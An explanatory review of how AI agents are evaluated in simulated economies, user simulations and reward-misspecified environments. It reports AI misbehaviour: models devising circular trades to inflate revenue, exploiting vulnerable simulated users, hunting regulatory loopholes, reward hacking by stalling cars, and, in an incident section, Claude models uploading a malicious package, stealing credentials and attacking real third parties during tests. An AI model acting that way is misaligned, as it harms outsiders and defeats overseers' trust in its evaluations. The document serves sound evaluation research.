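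Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, objects that Negishi weights make human welfare "more valuable in richer regions". She also finds them inconsistent. The models treat a dollar as worth less to richer people when comparing the present with a wealthier future, which is a reason to spend less on the climate now, but not when comparing rich and poor regions today. Stanton adds that most users of the models have never heard of the weights, partly because modellers describe them with phrases such as "equalizing the shadow price of capital".

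Defenders of the weights say they were never meant as an ethical theory. Negishi proved that they identify the outcome a competitive market would reach from the existing distribution of wealth. Modellers also considered huge transfers between regions politically unrealistic. One team that Stanton quotes feared that, without the weights, climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". William Nordhaus, who developed one of the leading models, wrote that if the distribution of wealth is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic and has no compelling normative properties" (quoted in Lang 2025, *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*).

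This is a fair defence of using the weights to predict what markets would do, but it doesn't justify using the result to recommend a policy. Readers can easily read an "optimal" carbon price as a recommendation.

Lang also shows that modellers can rule out transfers without changing the weights, by giving everyone's welfare equal weight and adding a separate rule that no money moves between regions. In his version of Nordhaus's model, the best worldwide carbon price in 2025 is then about 15% higher than with Negishi weights. The main reason is Africa, which has the fastest population growth and suffers the most from additional warming in this model. Negishi weights count its people's welfare the least. If the model also allows higher carbon prices in richer regions than in poorer ones, total emissions are 21% lower than with Negishi weights, because the extra cuts in rich countries outweigh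 the smaller cuts in the poorest regions. Lang shows theoretically that equal weights could lower the carbon price under other conditions.

Evaluators can apply the same separation to an AI planner. If parliament would never accept a tax rate above 60%, evaluators can forbid such rates in the simulator rather than hide the limit in a formula that gives the rich more weight.

Another approach is to avoid a single total for as long as possible. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains AI systems on several objectives at once and produces a range of policies. Someone still has to choose one, but they can see how much of one goal they would give up for another under each policy.

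### Recent tests of AI agents in simulated economies

*From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) traces research from the AI Economist to simulators in which language models work, spend and trade. The newest simulators are more detailed, but their builders still have to choose what counts as a good result.

In *Economic World Model* (2026), a language model sets pension policy, using a simulator to help predict the consequences. The researchers score the policies by how much money builds up in the pension fund, as a proxy for whether the system can last. With the simulator's help, the model chose a later retirement age, and people worked longer hours but consumed only modestly more. This may be sensible policy in an ageing country. But a bricklayer whose back gives out at 62 adds to the fund by waiting longer for his pension, so his lost years of retirement raise the policy's score.

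Other recent simulators put language models in charge of businesses. Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, test whether such agents keep a market stable and honest. In one scenario, five AI-run firms sell the same product to 50 simulated consumers for a year, and each consumer buys from the cheapest firm they can see. In another, AI buyers shop for used cars while a single swindler runs several seller accounts. The overall score is

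EAS = ¼ [(1 − b)(1 − σ) + d(1 − Φ) + m + p].

Here b is the share of firms that go bankrupt, and σ measures how much prices fluctuate. d is the share of fake sellers that buyers detect, and Φ is the share of purchases that involve deception. The last two terms are the market's survival rate, m, and the agents' profit, p. Karten and colleagues call the four parts stability, integrity, welfare and profitability, and weight them equally.

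"Welfare" here means that firms survive. The score includes consumers as possible victims of fraud, but it leaves out the prices they pay. Bankruptcies probably count twice, since they lower both stability and survival.

There is a good reason for this choice. Without special instructions, firms run by Gemini 3 Flash undercut each other until 87% of them went bankrupt, and the survivors then charged more than three times what the product cost them. Consumers lose from this collapse too. Karten and colleagues trained a small model to prevent it, which scored highest of the 20 they compared, at 0.79. During training, the average price settled near $2.00 for a product that costs a firm $1.00.

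Consumers and firms may disagree about whether $2.00 is a good price. If about 30 consumers a day each buy one item and the five firms share the sales equally, overheads add about 33 cents per item. A price of about $1.33 would then cover overheads and the other $1.00 or so that each item costs the firm, before a tax that the simulator charges on firms' cash. The remaining 67 cents or less per item is part of what consumers pay for stability. They might think stability is worth that much, but the score doesn't measure whether they do.

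A cartel is a more worrying case. If all five firms held their price at $3.00 and consumers kept buying, the score would go up because no firm would fail, prices would be steady and profits would grow. Karten and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to collude, so collusion belongs on the harm list for any such test. Reporting the average price next to the score would reveal it.

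The researchers' scaling can also change a ranking, because they divide each part of the score by the best result any tested model achieved. Suppose model A earns a profit of 100 and detects 50% of fake sellers, while model B earns 60 and detects 80%, and the two are otherwise equal. A scores 1 + 0.625 = 1.625 and B scores 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, so A leads. If a third model then earns 200 but detects hardly any fake sellers, A drops to 1.125 and B to 1.3, so B leads, although neither has changed its behaviour. Karten and colleagues accept that new models can shift old scores, because they want to measure agents against their competitors, but a regulator who needs to know whether an agent is safe would need a fixed standard.

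Microsoft's simulator makes nearly the opposite choice about whose money counts. In Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, AI agents order meals or hire contractors for simulated customers. A customer's utility is

U = V × F − P,

where V is what the customer would pay to have the request met and P is the price. F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The main metric, consumer welfare, is the sum of these utilities, so the businesses' income does not count. If an agent talks a restaurant down by a dollar, consumer welfare rises by a dollar, even though the restaurant has lost the same amount.

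Because F can only be 0 or 1, a good dinner without the live music the customer wanted scores no better than one the customer paid for but never received. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items requested, so a customer who wants a $30 dinner can add up to $60 to the total, before subtracting what they pay, while one who wants a $6 snack can add at most $12. An agent that served big spenders well and neglected everyone else could still get a high score. The simulated customers have no incomes, so an evaluator would have to add them to check whether poorer people get worse service.

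Bansal and colleagues also examined which offers the agents accepted and found a strong preference for the first one. This preference gave fast replies 10 to 30 times the advantage of better quality. A sum of customers' utilities could not have shown which businesses were losing out.

Even small details of a scoring rule can reward an agent for treating people badly. In *StoreBench* (2026), an AI agent runs an online shop. The designers checked 756 early trials for loopholes and found that the most profitable way to treat a customer owed a dollar was to refund 80 cents, because of how simulated customers decided whether to accept a refund. A rounding error also made some honest full refunds fail while smaller ones went through. Before the designers corrected these faults, an evaluator who looked only at profits would have ranked the stingiest agents highest.

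Agents can also raise a total without creating anything of value. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six AI agents run a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades, in which companies sell goods around a loop so that their revenue or income looks higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part, so whether the trades happened depended on which model ran the other company. The completed trades would count as growth if an evaluator added up revenue, but not if the evaluator counted the coffee that reached customers.

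## Using language models to play the people

The drivers, patients and workers in traffic, epidemic and tax simulators mostly follow programmed rules. HABIT's pedestrians replay the movements of real people, but they cannot answer questions. An AI agent that books flights or handles refunds has to talk to its users, so evaluators often have a language model play the users.

A typical evaluation of this kind uses language models for three roles besides the agent under test. One model writes the user's messages. Another plays the surroundings and makes up the result when the agent looks up a patient's record or unlocks a door. A third reads the transcript and judges whether the agent did any harm. Some evaluators use ordinary software for part of this. In τ-bench, a popular test of customer service agents, a language model plays a shopper or an airline passenger, but the agent works with a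 structured database, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the expected state.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that describing a situation to a model and asking what it would do is unlikely to show how an agent would behave. A questionnaire states the important facts in a few lines and offers a few possible answers, whereas a working agent may have to find the same facts among emails, chat messages and a fire safety policy, and can act in many more ways. They concede that their evidence is preliminary, but the argument gives evaluators a good reason to let the agent act, even though a questionnaire would be cheaper.

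### What goes into the prompt

When a language model plays the user, the evaluator describes the user's traits in a prompt, the model's written instructions, rather than setting them as numbers in code, as a traffic simulator does with a driver's patience. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a τ-bench task in which a customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat. The original prompt gives the customer's goal, name and postcode and describes him as detail-oriented, but it does not specify how well he writes English or how he reacts when the agent makes a mistake.

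If a prompt does not specify the customer's language and temper, the language model fills them in with patterns from its training, which tend towards long, polite messages.

The evaluator also decides whether the simulation includes anyone besides the user. In one scenario from *HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an AI agent manages a smart home. Smoke comes from the kitchen, and the user tries to convince the agent that there is no fire. Even if the home were in a block of flats, the test would include the neighbours only if the evaluator mentioned them or the model simulating the surroundings happened to add them.

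Language models have an advantage over SUMO here because they can invent a neighbour. But the neighbour may appear in one run and not in the next, so representation, one of the four conditions for detecting a harm, would vary from run to run. The judge may also ignore the neighbour if its checklist covers only the user and the house.

### Breadth, price and variety

The most obvious advantage of simulated users is that they reduce the time a study needs from people. Seshadri and colleagues expected real participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four shopping tasks. At that pace, the 7,920 conversations in HAICOSYSTEM's main experiment would take people around 1,200 hours, not counting recruitment.

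Users simulated by a language model can respond to questions that no programmer foresaw, and can play a liar in one run and a confused patient in the next. They also allow tests that would be wrong to run on real people, such as rewarding a chatbot for telling vulnerable users what they want to hear. A language model can also imitate tools that would be difficult or dangerous to connect to a test, such as a traffic control system.

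Safety results from this kind of simulator depend heavily on which model writes the scenarios. *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025) describes a society of 100 AI agents that specialise in fields such as finance, health and music. One model writes a scenario for a few of them, and another selects whose turn it is and sets each agent's beliefs and feelings. Several judges then score the agents for safety. Agents running on Nova Pro behaved unsafely 14.5% of the time when Nova Lite wrote the scenarios, and 65.3% of the time when DeepSeek R1 wrote them by the same method. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so neither figure is an estimate of how often Nova Pro would be unsafe in ordinary use.

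### HAICOSYSTEM

HAICOSYSTEM was an early attempt to test agents with simulated users and simulated tools together. Its 132 scenarios cover seven areas, including healthcare and finance. The researchers wrote 21 of them and had GPT-4o adapt the other 111 from earlier datasets, then checked and corrected the results. Each scenario ran with five simulated users who differed in traits such as occupation and personality, so each of the 12 tested models had 660 conversations. GPT-4o simulated the users and the surroundings, and also acted as judge.

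The judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on each of five kinds of risk: the harms on the scenario's own checklist, unsafe use of tools, harmful content, damage to society, and violations of law or rights. One "yes" was enough to classify the whole conversation as risky, so an offensive remark counted as much as prescribing a controlled drug without checking who the patient was. The share of risky conversations ranged from 49% to 71% across the 12 models, all of which are now old.

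In scenarios where the agent had tools, most models did more harm when the user was malicious. Well-meaning users sometimes prevented harm by supplying information when the agent asked for it. But each user's goal was part of the scenario, so malicious and well-meaning users also gave the agent different tasks, and the difference in harm may not be due entirely to the user's intent.

Another experiment ran the same 39 scenarios, based on known tricks for getting around a model's safety training, with the malicious user sending either one message or a series. GPT-4-turbo was riskier in the longer conversations for scenarios from the two older source collections, in one case about three times as risky, but not for those from the newest. The researchers suggest that GPT-4-turbo's safety training had already covered the older collections, so a single message from them no longer worked.

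Zhou, Kim and colleagues also had people check 100 conversations and found the simulated user believable in 92% of them. This suggests that individual conversations are realistic, but it can't show whether the users as a group resemble real ones. A test in which every customer is very patient would be unrealistic, for example, even if each customer were believable alone. The researchers warn against concluding that simulated users can fully replace real ones.

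### Simulated customers and real ones

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared a set of 1,000 real chatbot conversations with sets produced by seven simulators attempting the same tasks. Real users averaged 150 words per conversation. The six simulators that used general-purpose models averaged between 309 and 2,102, while the one trained specifically to imitate users averaged 90. Simulated users also tended to reveal more about their lives and praise the chatbot more often than real users.

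Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that differences between simulated users and real people can raise an agent's score. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, then had 31 simulators play the same role with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching as high as 77.8%. Very short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of GPT-4o's, and people were more likely to hold back details until the agent asked.

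The researchers combined behaviour, task success and customers' ratings into an index of realism from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a trial on 50 tasks, a prompt that described the known differences between simulators and people made one simulator more humanlike in some respects, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

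People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic scoring. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the scoring program had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as passes. Some participants may have been wrong, since a customer can't always tell whether a refund went through. Earlier audits had also found faults in the tasks themselves. But replacing only the simulated customers would not address the disagreement over scoring.

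Seshadri and colleagues asked which real people the simulated customers resemble. They recruited about 40 participants for most of their groups, and each participant attempted four of 18 shopping tasks. The researchers sorted the tasks into six levels according to how often the agent had succeeded with simulated customers, then calculated a *calibration error*:

error = Σᵢ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|.

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. The absolute value stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. Suppose simulated customers give success rates of 20% on hard tasks and 80% on easy ones, while people give 40% and 60%. With equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, both groups average 50%, but the calibration error is 20 percentage points.

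The table shows the results for participants aged 18 to 34, starting with the group that the simulated customers matched best.

| Group | Calibration error (percentage points) | Success rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

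Across all ages in the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The gap in success was widest among people aged 55 or over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though that age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The researchers had chosen tasks on which the agent averaged 50% success with simulated customers, so the simulated average was close to the result for Standard American English speakers but overestimated the agent's success with AAVE speakers by more than ten points.

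The dialect gap remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. They recruited only White speakers of the first dialect and Black speakers of the second, so they cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

Part of the calibration error is probably due to chance. The researchers ran each task only five times to find its level, and a task with a 20% success rate will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Some tasks at the "0%" level were probably easier than they looked. This does not explain the gap between dialects, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results.

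Small changes to the simulated customer had large effects. Switching the customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9% on all 115 shopping tasks. Giving the customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi increased it for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a local name and home make the customer more realistic.

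Checking realism with another language model is risky too. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a model judge scored simulated users above the reference dialogues, partly because its rubric favoured long conversations with many follow-up questions. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), by contrast, a model judged 998 pairs of real and imitated messages and rated the real ones more like a user's, at 4.07 against 2.94.

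Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend that evaluators compare many agents using simulated users, then report whether the ranking holds when real people take the users' place on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. For a safety test, those people should include the groups that the simulation is likely to represent least accurately.

### Whether language models flatten groups

Evaluators might hope to simulate more kinds of people by adding an age, race or income to the prompt. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from surveys, where researchers can compare a model's answers with those of real respondents.

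*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes an "average persona" problem, in which a model's typical answer may match people's, but its answers vary too little and differences between groups disappear. *Population Fidelity* (2026) finds that models come close to the centre of people's answers but rarely reproduce which groups resemble each other and which differ. Models may shrink or exaggerate the differences between groups, depending partly on whether researchers let the model write full answers or read off the probabilities it assigns to the next word.

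Describing a simulated person to a model can have very little effect on its answers. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing the person's entire demographic identity moved the model's answers by less than 2% of their error. The change did not reliably move them towards the target group's real answers, and descriptions of race worked worst. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), two of five models matched people's opinions less closely than a random baseline did.

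Models imitate a particular person better when researchers give them much more information about that person. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes simulated individuals who matched people's answers about 85% as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. Another set reached 87.7% of the human ceiling but varied less than real people. On new material, such "twins" correlated only weakly (about 0.20) with the people they copied. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) adds that researchers seldom compare such models with a simple table of how each demographic group answers, so it is often unclear whether the model improves on the table.

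These results come from survey answers rather than conversations, so they may not carry over exactly. But they suggest that simulated old and young users might behave almost identically. An agent would then get almost identical scores with both, and a report could wrongly present this as evidence that it treats old and young people equally well.

### Training on simulated approval

Simulated users can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used them to study when a model learns to please people in harmful ways. They trained 11 chat models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three environments: a life coach talking to people with problems such as substance abuse, a general chatbot giving advice about risky habits, and a chatbot discussing politics.

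After each reply, another language model predicted how satisfied the user would be, and that prediction was the reward. Half of the users were "gameable", which means they would reward a reply that was bad for them. One hoped to hear that smoking was a good way to stay thin. A separate judge scored each reply for harmful exploitation, and the researchers calculated

gap = harm score for gameable users − harm score for other users.

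A large gap means that the model has learned to exploit the vulnerable users in particular.

In the life-coach environment, larger models had smaller gaps (a rank correlation of −0.84). In the advice and politics environments, larger models had larger gaps (+0.81 and +0.72). Further experiments traced the reversal to features of the environment, including the chatbot's role and whether it had to infer from a user's writing that the user was gameable. A developer who tried only one environment could have concluded that larger models are safer or less safe, depending on which environment they tried.

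Eshuijs and colleagues interpret this as a change in the effect of safety training, which seems to protect larger models in one setting but not in another. But larger models are also more capable, so comparing models of different sizes does not isolate the effect of safety training. The comparison more directly supports the narrower conclusion that the effect of size depends on the environment.

The simulation stops once the user has reacted to the advice, so it never models a user taking up smoking and becoming ill. One user is a new parent who worries about exposing a child to second-hand smoke, but the child is mentioned only in the user's message and doesn't affect the reward. Leaving out these harms suits a study of flawed rewards, but it would be a serious gap in a test of whether a chatbot's advice is safe for families.

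### A simulated society without people

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) simulates institutions instead of individuals. Its test, SocioHack, contains 72 sets of rules in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. The researchers based 32 on real regulations, removing the corrections that authorities had later made to close loopholes. Another 20 contain invented loopholes, and the last 20 move those invented cases to fictional worlds.

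The model under test reads the rules and scoring criteria and writes a plan. A second language model translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, applies written rules to determine their effects, and calculates a score. The model under test receives more reward for higher-scoring plans. When it finds a loophole, the researchers' program adds a rule to close it, so the model has to find another.

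After training, the model rediscovered 61.25% of the known loopholes in the historical cases, although nobody had told it to look for them. The best method without training found 53.75% with the same number of attempts. Some of these loopholes may have been in the model's pretraining data, but that would also have helped the methods without training, so it does not easily explain the difference.

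The measurements appear fairly reliable. The judge that matched plans to known loopholes agreed with people's final verdict in 93 of 100 cases, and people accepted 89.8% of the sampled translations from plan to action. However, an exploit that matches none of the listed actions cannot earn a reward, so the test may miss some loopholes.

SocioHack's simulated society consists of variables and rules, with no people who can complain, organise or change their behaviour. One historical case is the "Texas two-step", in which a company moves its legal liabilities into a new company that then files for bankruptcy. In such a simulation, people with claims against the company appear at most as a number, which affects the score only if the criteria include it. SocioHack can therefore show regulators where a rule is weak, but not how much people would lose if someone exploited it.

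### When the outsiders were real

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside partner's misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the instructions specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

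Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model broke into another organisation's system but stopped when it recognised that its target was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the exercise but later attacked third parties too.

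The open connection caused these incidents. The test design contained no outsiders, but adding simulated bystanders would not have closed the connection. Anthropic believes that properly isolated tests would have prevented all four incidents. The incidents involved only seven runs, so they don't show how often models attack outsiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes them from a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported, in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

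As the case illustrates, if the simulated network contains only the target, a model that would attack a bystander can get the same score as one that would not, even when the test works as planned. Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier testing did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation.

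Anthropic has since built such exercises, with a simulated internet and simulated third parties. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because the model running the simulation tries to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often similar conditions occur in real use.

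The results are also hard to interpret because, in every run with severe harm, the model's written reasoning correctly described the situation as fake in some way. Messages from the simulated people may have given this away, since a language model wrote them. The exercises therefore don't show how the models would treat people they believed were real. The Opus 4.7 incident provides more direct evidence, because that model recognised the company as real, assumed it was part of the exercise, and attacked it without checking.

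## Testing what the evaluation misses

Anthropic found a gap in its tests only after its models had broken into real systems. Evaluators can look for such gaps beforehand, and this matters more as AI systems improve. A weak driving system that doesn't account for ambulances will delay some of them by accident. A stronger one, trained to shorten its own passengers' journeys, may learn to block junctions to save a few seconds, which would raise its score but delay ambulances more often.

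### What happens to values the metric leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete goal must lead to a bad outcome. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, each measuring something people want more of. People's true utility, U, depends on all L numbers, but the AI maximises a proxy that depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C rises with every number. Each number has a minimum.

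Their first theorem is that if the AI keeps raising the proxy until the world settles into a final state, everything the proxy leaves out ends at its minimum. If something left out were still above its minimum, the AI could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so the world would not yet have reached its final state.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends articles or videos. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being, but they reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. True utility is the sum of all four values, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the values start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, a total of 18, and cannot fall below zero. As the system shifts resources to the first two, the total can rise to 20, when all four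 values equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and variety and well-being at zero.

According to the second theorem, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level if two conditions hold. First, for every level of utility, the states that are at least that good and within the cost limit form a bounded region. Second, something the proxy leaves out can fall far enough.

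Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows how much that proviso matters, using an example with two values, x and y. Neither can be negative, 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, and true utility is x + y. An AI that maximises x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. Utility therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 if both values started at 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if both started at 2, even though the AI ignored y. The theorem also excludes any utility function with a worst possible level, and it concerns the long run without specifying how long that is.

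Neth proposes a condition that is easier to apply. If the proxy leaves out something that is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that thing at its minimum is worse than today, then maximising the proxy must eventually make things worse than they are now. An evaluator can check this for each item on the harm list. For example, if a city where ambulances never arrive would be worse than the present one however fast the other traffic moved, then leaving ambulances out of the metric is dangerous once a system optimises hard enough.

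Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the harm can be avoided if the AI keeps everything outside the proxy constant, or if people revise the proxy often enough to cover whatever matters most at the time. The second remedy also requires an AI that wastes no resources. Neth objects that people would have to measure the things they left out because they couldn't measure them.

A developer can create the same pressure without training on the metric. If a company tests 50 versions of its software and releases the one with the highest score, it selects for whatever raises the score, including harms that the metric does not measure.

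### Nine altered rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied the problem experimentally in four simulated environments: motorway traffic, the COVID-19 epidemic in PandemicSimulator, the blood sugar of a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each environment, they wrote a "true" reward and one or more proxies for it, nine proxies in all. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy, then scored the networks by the true reward. Depending on the environment, the largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

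| Environment | "True" reward | Change in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | As above | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | As above | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | As above | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
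| Epidemic | Low health, economic and political costs | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No |
| Epidemic | As above | No political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | As above | Penalty for shooting | No |
| Blood sugar | Low cost of treatment | Health risk instead of cost | Yes, but not suddenly |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those it dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. The true reward fell in one of the four cases where the proxy only changed the weights of the right quantities, and in four of the five where it replaced a quantity, dropped one or measured it in fewer places. Nine hand-picked cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that omissions are worse than slightly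 wrong weights.

The answer also depends on how one makes a system more capable. Larger networks did no worse at Riverraid, but longer training on the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement eventually lowered the true reward.

In the merging case, simulated human drivers travel along a motorway while the network controls cars that join from a ramp. The designers want short commutes but reward average speed. Small networks merge their cars, which slows the other cars a little. Larger networks stop their cars on the ramp and never let them merge.

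Some invented numbers show why this earns a higher reward. Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and one is on the ramp, all with 5 kilometres to go. If the last car merges, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second and arrive after 250 seconds. If it waits for an hour, the other 19 travel at 25 metres per second and arrive after 200 seconds. While it waits, the average speed is

(19 × 25 + 0) / 20 = 23.75 metres per second,

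which is higher than before. But once the last car has finally made its own 200-second journey, the average commute is

(19 × 200 + 3,800) / 20 = 380 seconds.

A tester who knew only the average speed would choose the network that left someone stuck on the ramp. Tests of smaller networks would not have revealed this problem, because those networks all merged.

In the epidemic case, the proxy covered infections and the severity of restrictions but not political cost. The larger network tightened restrictions earlier, before many people were in intensive care, and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules may provoke unrest when people see few signs of an epidemic. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would call it a success.

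### The "true" reward is also a choice

The blood sugar case is the clearest example. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who is short of money, so the true reward was the cost of treatment and the proxy was the risk to health. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall.

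*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reused the traffic, epidemic and blood sugar simulators but reversed the rewards for blood sugar, making health the true reward and cost part of the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) did the same. The original and reversed designs are both defensible, but the same treatment could count as a failure in one and a success in the other.

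Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, went further and gave each simulator two alternative "ground-truth" rewards. One of the traffic rewards is average speed, the proxy that failed in 2022. One of the epidemic rewards favours strict, steady restrictions even when few people are infected.

They also asked a language model, Gemini 3, to write reward functions from very detailed descriptions of what the designer wanted. They then compared how the written and intended rewards ranked the same runs, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The score was 1.00 when the goal was average speed alone, but 0.17 when it was a balance between speed and safe distances. Simple goals are evidently much easier to turn into reward functions than trade-offs, which is one reason incomplete metrics are so common.

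Laidlaw and colleagues found that under ordinary, human-like driving, higher average speed went with shorter total commute time. After training on speed, the score for commute time was about 25 times worse than under ordinary driving. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so records of their driving contain almost no cases in which average speed is high because somebody is stuck. An evaluator who checks a metric against historical data may therefore trust it too much, so the check has to include the behaviour of the system under test.

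Their remedy was to penalise the AI for reaching situations that ordinary drivers rarely reach. In the traffic simulation, the best version did better than ordinary driving and almost as well as an AI trained on the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, it recovered only about a fifth of the possible improvement. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead train the AI against the worst reward that still correlates with the proxy to a chosen degree. Both methods are useful precautions, but they require someone to estimate how closely the proxy tracks a true reward that has not been written down.

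Pan and colleagues used networks that are tiny by current standards. In the merging case, the network they treated as trustworthy had a single layer of four units. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) reports that a method using a language model as the optimiser did substantially better than reinforcement learning on the same traffic and blood sugar tasks, with an equal budget of simulator steps. Better optimisers may find the flaws in a reward sooner, so evaluators need ways to find them first.

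### Scoring the same runs again

The easiest check is to score existing runs on outcomes that the metric leaves out. Pan and colleagues could see that traffic had got worse because they calculated commute times as well as speeds.

An evaluator can calculate a separate result for each listed harm that has a recorded variable, broken down by group where the simulator stores groups. The most informative comparison is between successive versions of the system. If the main score improves from one version to the next while another outcome gets worse, the system may be trading one for the other.

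If somebody kept the full logs, rescoring requires little more than data storage and a few days of an analyst's time. But it produces false alarms. If an evaluator examines 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking worse by luck, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Repeating the comparison on fresh runs will usually show whether an alarm was false.

Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad behaviour automatically, without anyone choosing the outcomes to check, by measuring how far each network's actions departed from those of a small, trusted one. They judged each detector by the chance that it would rank a bad network above an acceptable one, where guessing would score 50%. One detector reached 89% in a traffic bottleneck but only 45% in the epidemic. Every detector they report scored below 60% in at least one case. The test also relied on one of the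 researchers to label networks "acceptable" or "problematic" according to their true reward.

Rescoring cannot reveal a harm that the simulator never recorded.

### Changing the people in the simulator

The next check is to rerun the test with different simulated agents, as HABIT did when it put recorded human movements into CARLA. For the merging case, an evaluator could replace the orderly drivers with impatient ones who leave short gaps. In an epidemic simulation, the evaluator could add a care home.

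Ideally, the evaluator changes one thing at a time and keeps the number and timing of encounters the same, a control that HABIT lacked. The evaluator also needs enough encounters to detect a difference. If a car fails in 2% of its encounters with one group and 4% with another, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires roughly 1,100 encounters with each group.

Building new agents can take weeks, and every comparison requires new runs. An unchanged score is also hard to interpret, because the system may treat both groups equally well or the new agents may behave just like the old ones, as can happen when a language model plays customers of different ages. A quick check of the agents' own behaviour, such as walking speed or message length, will usually show which.

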